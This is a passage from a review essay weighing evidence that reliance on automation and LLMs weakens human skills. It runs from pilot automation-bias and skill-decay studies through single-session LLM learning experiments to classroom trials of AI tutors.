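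Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar difference in 1971 among people who had learned instrument flying and then stopped for four months. Their hand-eye skills lasted, but they became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. The agreement between the two studies is useful because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots, some of whom may never have navigated well, and no comparison group that had flown without automation.

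The pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight most often tended to make more navigation errors. The researchers took this to mean that skill fades when people stop following what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but these pilots may always have been worse navigators.

### Recent practice and years of experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British budget airline. Each flew a simulated approach with one engine failed and no autopilot, then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway. Their total flying time ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours and had no significant correlation with any measure of how well they flew. If supervising automation maintained manual skills, one would expect pilots with more hours to fly better by hand. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the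 past month did hold their speed more steadily.

Ebbatson concluded that recent practice of manual flying matters more than long-term experience of it, measured by hours on older, less automated aircraft, but the statistics are less clear. The thesis lists 12 significant correlations of performance with recent practice and six with long-term experience, but the reported p-values appear to come from a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for long-term experience. With the two-sided test for both, about five correlations with recent practice would remain significant, compared with six for long-term experience.

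Recent practice still has some support, because pilots with more of it kept the aircraft closer to its target speed, whereas those with more long-term manual experience differed only in how they moved the controls. However, pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

Long-haul pilots offer a better test, because their schedules limit how often they land. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours but had made only three or four landings each in the past month. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and had made nearly 17 landings. On a manual approach, seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits used in licence tests. The captains were also 20 years older on average and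 flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both kinds of fleet. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or the time since flight school. The pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, but this is the strongest of these studies, and its result fits the others. Gan and Gan describe how aviation and nuclear regulators already act on the idea that skill depends on recent practice by requiring a minimum amount of it.

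A code reviewer's long career may therefore be weak evidence of what they can still do unaided. Pilots are not always good judges of their own manual skill. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought that operating automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. But Gillen (2010), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high degree of skill. As a group, they flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for US airline certification.

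### Losing track while the computer works

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to study out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. An expert system, an early kind of AI program, helped people or took over from them, leaving them with varying amounts of control, and then failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation were slower to decide what to do next. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had switched from actively working the problem out to passively taking in the system's output.

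This suggested changing how work was divided between people and machines. Designers had traditionally given each task entirely to one or the other. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored arrangements in which the two shared a task, which researchers hoped would keep operators involved.

A reviewer's education has little to do with this problem, but the distinction between active and passive work may still matter for learners. If people who accept a system's answers understand a task less well while doing it, they may also remember less of it afterwards. But Endsley and Kiris measured awareness and decision time, not learning.

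### Following advice that one could have checked

The classic experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

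Over 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41 percent), while students without it, who had to watch for everything themselves, missed 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one of them followed none.

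Lack of competence can't explain these errors. Both groups had learned the same simple task, and the students without the aid noticed almost every event that the others often missed. The students with the aid didn't check it, even though they thought it made mistakes. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82 percent of the time, when the real figure was 94 percent.

Overall, the aid's users responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the group without it, because they did better on the 88 events where its advice was right. But an overseer is needed for the other 12 events, where its advice was not right.

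The trade magazine article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits, but students at a desktop computer are weak evidence for that conclusion. Mosier, Skitka and Heers set similar traps for professional pilots who flew with computerised displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it may arise because careful people both feel accountable and check more.

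The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that were not there. So asking a reviewer afterwards what she checked may not reveal much.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research together with work on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system poorly because it usually works. Gan and Gan's point that training and instructions don't protect experts from automation bias comes from this review, which found complacency in experts too. In one experiment, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, considerably fewer of them spotted a conflict than when they had worked without it. Complacency was most common when people had several tasks at once, and it was much weaker when the system's reliability varied over time. This supports Bainbridge's suspicion that a system that almost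 never fails is hard to monitor well.

These results suggest that competence alone doesn't secure oversight, but it can still help. In another experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey covered, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups were complacent.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a well-taught reviewer would catch 90 of 100 faults if she read everything carefully, and a poorly taught one would catch 50. In Skitka's experiment, people with an aid noticed about 40 percent fewer of the events the aid failed to flag than people without one. If relying on AI reduced both reviewers' catches by the same proportion, they would catch 54 and 30. The well-taught reviewer would still catch 24 more faults, down from 40 more. The real difference could be smaller, or it could be larger because a reviewer who can't judge the code has more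 reason to accept whatever the AI tells her about it.

### What carries over to people still learning

Nearly everyone in the studies of skill loss had already learned the skill, so the studies are good evidence for skill decay but provide almost none about failure to acquire skills in the first place. Casner and colleagues warn that their recommendations assume pilots have already mastered the skills, and that reducing basic training could invalidate their findings.

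According to Haslbeck and colleagues, flight schools train pilots intensively in manual control before introducing them to automation, whereas a student can use an LLM from her first exercise. The closest parallel in aviation is pilots who start out in highly automated cockpits. Veillette raised the concern in 1995, and Friedrich (2021) repeats it, that these pilots may never get the chance to develop much manual skill. Veillette's simulator study found that pilots accustomed to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than other pilots. They may have lost manual skill, or some of them may never have fully developed it.

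The evidence on decay also makes the persistence link harder to judge. Ana, who wrote her own programs, left the course ten points ahead of Ben, who delegated his. If both then spend two years approving AI-written code and never program, Ana may lose much of her lead through disuse. She would probably still be able to relearn faster, which helps if her employer gives her time to practise but not if she has to catch a faulty change immediately. We can't tell from the pilot studies how much of her lead would survive, because none followed people who started with different levels of skill.

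## Single-session experiments on learning with an LLM

To find out whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill by doing their practice for them, researchers have to test people who are learning something new. The quickest way is to have a random half of the participants practise with an LLM, then test everyone without it on the same day. In these experiments on the learning link, some groups learned less with AI, some learned about the same, and some learned more.

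### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether developers who use AI for unfamiliar work still learn the skills they would need to supervise it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a server's reply.

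The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone received a short explanation of the Trio concepts involved. A random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and would write a full, correct solution to either task on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could and paid each person a flat $150.

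The developers then took an unaided quiz of 14 questions worth 27 points, which Shen and Tamkin designed with oversight in mind. Depending on the question, the developers had to find errors in code, work out what a piece of code did, or explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because a developer can easily fix a syntax error by searching the web or asking an AI.

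The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.74 SD (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17 percent, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percent. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives the averages as about 50 percent with AI and 65 percent without. The AI users weren't significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes against 25. However, all 26 of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

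The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is plausible: both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. This fits Bainbridge's argument on a small scale, since the developers with AI got less practice at fixing errors. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown in advance, and each type of question made up only part of a 14-question quiz. Debugging questions are also only a proxy for catching an AI's errors at work.

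With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so it could be much smaller than the headline figure. The direction of the gap is fairly well supported, and the developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

Shen and Tamkin first ran four pilot studies, and in two of them participants' unauthorized use of AI nearly made the design unworkable. In the first, with 39 people from an online work platform, 35 percent of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, copied the instructions into a chatbot and pasted the results back. In the second, with 107 people, about a quarter of the control group did the same despite explicit warnings. Some participants also used AI on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could record screens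 and check that people complied.

If a quarter of the control group also has an LLM do its practice, the two groups become more alike and a real loss in learning looks smaller. Cheating on the quiz is worse, because the quiz then no longer measures what people can do unaided. Any experiment may have these problems if it recruits people online and the researchers can't see their screens.

The fourth pilot, with 20 people, had a quiz gap of 1.7 SD, more than twice the gap in the main study. Only 60 percent of its control group finished both tasks, compared with 90 percent of the AI users, largely because people got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. Because small pilots tend to exaggerate effects, they planned the main study on the assumption that the true effect would be about half as large as the pilot's.

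### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups, based on what they asked, how often they asked and how long they spent coding. The groups add up to 24 of the 26 AI users.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
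| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly above the control group, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33 percent. This gap may not mean that AI does no harm to learning for people who use it to understand their work and halves learning for everyone else.

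The experiment can't support that conclusion, because Shen and Tamkin randomised who got the assistant but let people choose how to use it. A developer who already knew a similar library could ask sensible questions about concepts, while one who was lost might just paste in error messages. The four people who kept asking the AI to find errors took 31 minutes, longer than any other group, so they were probably struggling. Some of them would have scored badly without AI as well. The control group must include similar people, but nobody can identify them, so those four can't be fairly compared with anyone. With groups this small, one unusual person can also shift an average by 10 or 20 points.

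Only four of the 25 AI users whose recordings survived asked for nothing but code. The other 21 asked for at least one explanation, so the 15-point gap comes from a group in which most people made some effort to understand. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the gap would have been wider if everyone had asked only for code. They also expect coding agents to do more harm, because users who don't have to compose questions think even less. Both ideas are reasonable, but they didn't test either. As of late 2026, agents routinely do whole tasks of this kind, so the experiment may understate the harm to a developer who learns a library today.

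### Fractions without the chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used simpler tasks and many more people. They ran three experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a side panel for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared, and the last three problems served as the test. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

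People who had used AI solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group, a difference of 0.45 SD. They also skipped more of the problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People who were bad at fractions could get three right with the AI's answers but not without them. These rules excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, which would have created a gap even if AI had no effect.

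The second experiment fixed this by having everyone first solve three easy problems alone, and using the results to decide who stayed in. It also gave the control group a side panel with worked solutions to those problems, so that both groups lost an aid before the test. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the control group 77 percent, a gap of 0.20 SD (p = 0.019), which is less than half the gap in the first experiment. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7 percent, was not statistically significant.

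Liu and colleagues then asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent.

The last figure shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People who ignored the AI worked without it, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they must have been more able or more determined to begin with. The groups didn't differ significantly on the opening problems, but three easy problems are a weak test for such differences.

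Randomisation allows a rough correction, because the control group should contain about the same mix of people. Suppose that having the AI available made no difference to those who ignored it or only asked for hints. Their counterparts in the control group would then also have scored 89 and 76 percent respectively. Since the control group averaged 77 percent overall, the counterparts of the answer-seekers must have scored about 75. The answer-seekers scored 65, so on this assumption taking the answers lowered their scores by about ten points. That is probably the best available estimate of delegation's effect in this experiment, though it would change if hints raised or lowered scores.

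The third experiment used reading questions of the kind found in American college entrance tests. People read two short texts and chose how one writer would respond to the other's text. After five practice questions, the AI group answered 76 percent of the three test questions correctly and the control group 89 percent (0.42 SD). The AI group also skipped 8 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent in the control group. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

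### Lost skill, lost motivation or surprise

A lower score after people lose access to the AI could mean that they had learned less, had stopped trying, or were disoriented by the sudden change. Liu and colleagues emphasise the first two explanations, and the difference between the explanations matters for oversight.

Motivation clearly explains some of the AI group's shortfall. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in all three experiments the AI group's extra skipping equals roughly half of its shortfall. In the first, its skip rate was 9 points higher and its solve rate 17 points lower. This comparison is rough, because people would have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway, and others may have entered a careless answer instead of skipping. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so people had little reason to make an effort once they could no longer use the AI.

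The reading experiment also suggests a loss of effort. Reading comprehension develops over years, so five questions can't have taught the control group much. A 13-point gap after a few minutes is easier to explain if people who had been getting instant answers read the next texts less carefully.

Practice may matter more with fractions, but "lost skill" is still the wrong description. Most adults learned fractions at school and then rarely used them. The control group spent about ten minutes refreshing that skill, and its practice included one of the three test problems. The AI group may not have had that refresher before the test. Liu and colleagues note that the answer-seekers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the opening problems. But the opening problems had one step each and two of the three test problems were harder, so we would expect lower scores even from people whose skill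 hadn't changed. The control group stayed level, most likely because it had practised.

Surprise probably explains less than the phrase "without warning" implies. Participants in the AI group didn't know when they would lose ChatGPT, but they were told at the start that it wouldn't be available for some problems. In the second experiment, the control group also lost its panel, though three worked examples they had already seen were a much smaller loss than an AI that solves everything. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That feeling might pass in ten minutes or grow with daily use.

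Paying people for correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from motivation, and testing them again the next day would show whether any gap remained after the annoyance wore off. Shen and Tamkin's quiz is somewhat less open to these doubts, because both groups moved from coding to a different kind of task.

Lost motivation also harms oversight, because a reviewer who gives up early will miss faults she could have caught. But a break or a better incentive might restore her effort, so lost motivation is closer to automation bias than to missing competence.

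Participants may also have used outside help, a problem that the pilots exposed. Liu and colleagues asked people not to, and rejected decimal answers to discourage calculators. If some people in the control group kept their own chatbot open throughout, their test scores would be too high and the gap between the groups would look too large. People in the AI group could also have opened one when the panel was removed, which would make the gap look too small.

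### Trials that found no loss

The experiment closest to an ordinary programming class took place in Munich. According to Contractor and Reyes's survey of similar trials, researchers randomised 452 students on an introductory course to three groups for a 90-minute Java programming exercise. One group had a guarded tutor called Iris, another had unrestricted ChatGPT, and the third had no AI but could use the web. Both AI groups scored higher than the third group on the exercise, but a supervised, unaided test found that neither had learned measurably more or less (differences of −0.07 SD for Iris and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT).

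The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) also reports that students with AI felt less frustrated, and that only Iris made them more interested in the work itself. In its summary, the university warns that ChatGPT leads students into a "comfort trap" in which they learn less. The ChatGPT group did as well on the test as the students without AI, which doesn't support that warning but doesn't rule it out either. The researchers analysed only 275 of the 452 students, and with about 90 in each group they could easily have missed a loss of 0.20 SD, the size Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment.

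In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the rest worked without the internet. After a first task that everyone did alone, the apprentices attempted three more, one from their curriculum and two deliberately beyond it. Those with AI scored 26 to 44 percentage points higher, roughly doubling their performance. Immediately after each task, everyone answered four comprehension questions without AI. The AI group did no worse on these questions, and did better on several tasks.

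This is good evidence that people can get a lot of help and still understand what they have just handed in. It is weaker evidence that they could do a similar task alone next time, because Brosch and colleagues asked about the material but didn't set such a task without AI. The apprentices in the control group also had no help when they got stuck. On the hardest tasks, AI greatly raised the share of apprentices who submitted a real answer. Apprentices with a textbook and a search engine might have understood more than either group.

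Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human tutors in *StudentBench*. Their company, Handshake AI, invited students to take a practice section of the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. The 2,383 participants then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with a human expert, or watching videos on unrelated subjects. Afterwards they took a second test with new questions. Students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The difference between AI and human tutors was about half a point, small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to call them equivalent overall and in mathematics, though not in verbal reasoning.

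No group spent the hour practising alone, so we can't tell whether students learned more from the AI than they would have from a book of practice questions. Students also had little chance to delegate work, because the AI tutors planned a lesson around each student's mistakes and set problems for the student to solve, and the students had no homework to hand over. StudentBench therefore provides little evidence against a claim about students who delegate their work to AI.

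### A trial in which unrestricted access helped

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports the most favourable result for unrestricted access, from a trial in Berlin. In the trial, 334 university students studied an excerpt of up to seven pages from an economics textbook for 25 minutes, then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without help, earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Some students had only the text, while others also had a GPT-4 tutor that drew its answers from the text, either for the whole session or only after ten minutes of reading.

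Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which was not statistically significant. The two tutor groups differed by 0.21 SD, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.066). Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the students who waited would score higher than those with immediate access, because they expected immediate access to make students stop reading. But students with immediate access read for nearly six minutes before their first question, and asked roughly six questions in all.

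"Unrestricted" here means only that students could use the tutor whenever they liked. They had no essay or exercise for it to write. Their only task was to learn the text, which the tutor couldn't do for them. The control group also had an unusually dull task, reading the same few pages for 25 minutes without being able to take notes, highlight anything or leave early. Asking a chatbot questions was the only active way to study that any student had.

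### What might account for the split

Students in Berlin had nothing to delegate, whereas the AI in the fraction experiments could do the exact activity that built the skill. The obvious explanation is that AI harms learning when it replaces practice and helps when it adds explanation. Contractor and Reyes express this idea in a simple model where reading and writing both produce knowledge, and writing also produces the graded essay. An AI tutor helps the student learn more from each minute of reading. But once an AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves the grade, so she does less of it and learns less. Whether AI helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

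Most evidence on types of use is correlational, like Shen and Tamkin's table. Experiments that steer a random group of learners towards a particular way of using the same tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including a Turkish school trial. In four of them, learners steered away from delegation scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. The largest effect comes from an experiment in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who followed a structured sequence of prompts did far better than those who used the AI as they pleased, and the latter did about as well as students with only the lecture slides. The two exceptions are the Munich trial, where students learned no more from a guarded tutor than from ChatGPT, and a Nottingham experiment, where written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't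 raise their scores.

The type of use can't be the whole answer, though. Most of Shen and Tamkin's developers and most of Contractor and Reyes's students asked for explanations, yet the developers learned less than their control group and the students learned more than theirs. What the control groups did may explain the difference. Developers without AI spent the session fixing errors in Trio code and then answered questions about such errors. Students without AI spent over half of their time writing an essay and then took a multiple-choice test of facts. Students with AI shifted about 5 percent of their time from writing to reading and searching, which was better preparation for that test.

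The results roughly track what the control group did. Losses appear where it practised exactly what the test measured, as in the fraction experiments and the Trio quiz, and gains where it reread a text, watched unrelated videos or got stuck with no help. Two critical reviews of research on ChatGPT in education are consistent with this pattern. According to *Color Me Confounded*, studies in which ChatGPT came out ahead often compared groups that differed in more than their access to it. *ChatGPT in Education* treats the control group's activities as something readers must know to interpret an effect.

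In the Munich trial, ChatGPT could complete the exercise and the control group was programming, so one would expect a loss, but the trial didn't detect one. Perhaps the control students copied solutions from the web, or perhaps the trial was too small.

Differences in incentives could also explain these results, and the experiments can't rule this out. Fischer and colleagues paid for each correct answer on the test, and Contractor and Reyes gave a lottery ticket for each one. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to hurry, and Liu and colleagues told people that their answers wouldn't affect their pay. Rewards for correct answers give people a reason to learn from the AI, whereas a flat fee gives them a reason to let it finish the task. A student with homework due now and an exam in three months has both reasons.

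Study time also matters. Contractor and Reyes held it almost constant, so their students couldn't use AI to finish early. They say that students elsewhere probably do, and that their result therefore doesn't imply that AI raises learning overall. In the Nottingham trial, which gave 572 students a short lesson in Esperanto, those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and scored about the same on the test as students who could only browse the web.

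Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomised trials with students, excluding their own, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD on unaided tests. This result counts against the more alarming headlines, but it doesn't settle whether using an LLM weakens learning. The pool combines tutors with guardrails and unrestricted chatbots, and single sessions and trials that lasted weeks. It also covers only students, so it leaves out the clearest losses, which were among Shen and Tamkin's developers and Liu and colleagues' online participants.

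The single-session experiments give moderate support to the learning link, but only when people let an AI do the task they would otherwise have practiced on. The loss in that situation is probably real and may be modest. In the second fraction experiment, the largest and best controlled, it was 0.20 SD for the whole AI group and perhaps ten percentage points for those who took the answers.

### The day after

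These experiments were too short for anyone to lose a skill permanently. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the coding tasks, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes. The developers who worked without AI will forget much of what they learned about Trio unless they use it again, and those who used AI could probably catch up with another half-hour of practice. The gap would do little harm to oversight if one more session could close it.

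The gap could also widen, because a student who delegates the early assignments may find the later ones too hard to do without delegating them too. Or she may notice before the exam that she can't program, and spend a week catching up. An hour-long experiment can't show which of these will happen.

There is also little evidence that the gains last. Contractor and Reyes still found a lead after a week, but the evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.068). Fischer and colleagues ran no later test, so the 0.34 SD gain in Berlin could have faded as quickly as any loss.

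## Classroom trials over weeks and months

Trials in real courses are a better guide than one-hour experiments to what students know by the time of an exam, because the students have teachers, homework and weeks of material to learn. They are also harder to control, because students who are supposed to work without AI can open a chatbot at home, and many who are given an AI tutor hardly use it.

### The trial in Turkey

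Much of the later work starts from a trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). The researchers gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice, then tested them without AI. The trial took place in about fifty classes at one large school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum.

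The control group practised with textbooks and class notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed only to act as a mathematics tutor. The third group had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, teachers contributed to GPT Tutor's design, and it guided students with hints instead of giving them the answer. A student who asked GPT Base to solve an equation could copy out the solution, whereas GPT Tutor might only suggest which term to move first.

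Practice scores rose by 48 percent with GPT Base and 127 percent with GPT Tutor. On the exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group. These percentages are relative to the control group's score, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

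A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the control group last, although it tied for the best exam result. Students with GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems correctly as the control group. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm, but its users seem to have learned no more than the students who worked from a textbook.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch. The comparison between the two programs supports this, because both ran on GPT-4 but only GPT Base, which would give students the solutions, led to a clear drop in test scores. GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, so better hints may explain part of the difference. This is still the best classroom evidence linking AI tutors to weaker learning, since the researchers randomised access to a tool that could do the students' practice for them and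 then tested the students without it.

### Two studies by one researcher

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two seemingly contradictory studies released in October 2026 by Jing Liu, an education researcher at the University of Maryland. In the first, an Arizona school district offered 6,000 middle school students a mathematics practice website called Goblins during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor gave step-by-step help by text, voice and virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised end-of-year test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

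Two problems a week is so little practice that Goblins may not account for the whole difference. Motivated students may have done more problems, and some teachers may have set more work of every kind. Students were not randomly assigned to Goblins, and Barshay warns that the study can't prove it caused the gain. The level of use is more informative, since half the students reached two problems a week, while the rule of thumb for educational software is that about 5 percent of students use it as directed. By the more usual standard of half an hour a week, 6 percent of students used Goblins enough, about the same as for other software.

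The second study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, was a randomised trial at Liu's own university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a chatbot to their course websites in autumn 2025. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected. The trial included 2,379 students in subjects from English to biology. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the chatbot. Across all courses the gap was 0.29 SD, a borderline result (p < 0.10). Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was also 0.90 SD lower among students with access.

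Few students used the chatbot, though. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that by the researchers' own figures, only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those had only one session. He doubts that so little use could produce such large effects.

A rough calculation supports him. If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, each would have to lose about 2.5 SD to pull the average down by 0.37 SD, enough to move a typical student into the bottom 1 percent of the class. To explain the fall in participation, each user would have to drop by 6 SD, which isn't credible.

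Something else must have differed between the two sets of classes. With only about 15 instructors in each group, one group could by chance have had stricter graders or instructors who set fewer online quizzes. Instructors who had the chatbot may also have changed how they taught. Course grades are also a poor substitute for an unaided test because they often include homework, which students in either group could have done with ChatGPT.

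Nearly three quarters of the requests from the few students who used the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on their own work. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. The Maryland trial therefore provides little evidence about delegation or tutoring, but better evidence that most students will ignore a chatbot if a university simply adds one to the course website.

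### Guarded tutors in ordinary lessons

The most favourable large trial is Google's test of its own product. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers preregistered the trial by publishing their plan in advance. They tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that takes students through a problem step by step. Google asked teachers in half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in total. The other classes had their usual lessons.

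Students in the Gemini classes ended up 0.26 SD ahead (p = 0.029), counting all of them, however much they used Gemini. Because the trial had only 48 classes, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.5 SD.

Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* puts the gain over eight weeks at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, but this conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year. Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the Goblins study, equated 0.11 SD with three months of learning. At that rate, a gain of 0.26 SD would be about seven months.

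The result doesn't contradict the one from Turkey. Students used Guided Learning during lessons with a teacher present, so they had much less opportunity to delegate their work than students doing homework unsupervised. Google reports that students were trying to understand the material in over 90 percent of conversations. The trial also compared these lessons with ordinary ones, so the gain includes any effect of the computers and the change of routine.

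Oreopoulos and Low found a much smaller effect in a longer trial, which ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools (*One Click Away*, 2026). Randomly assigned students spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions using Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. This raised their mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. According to the paper, the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice alone, so the AI may have added nothing.

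One reason is that students didn't like the tutor, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. Any guarded tutor that withholds answers prevents delegation only while students are using it, and a student who finds its questions annoying can ignore them or, at home, ask ChatGPT.

Oreopoulos and other colleagues also tried to give students a reason to work through their mistakes. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee practised on a mathematics program with or without an AI tutor. Half of each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly on a skill before moving on, so they couldn't get far without being able to do the problems themselves. The students with AI completed fewer questions but answered more accurately. A week later, students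 with both the AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule had learned slightly more, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*.

### Better homework and the same exams

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, tested GPTutor, an AI tutor for writing mathematical proofs, in a course at an American university. They randomly assigned 155 volunteers to get access after either the first or the second midterm exam. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher (about 0.23 SD). That lead disappeared once the other group had access too.

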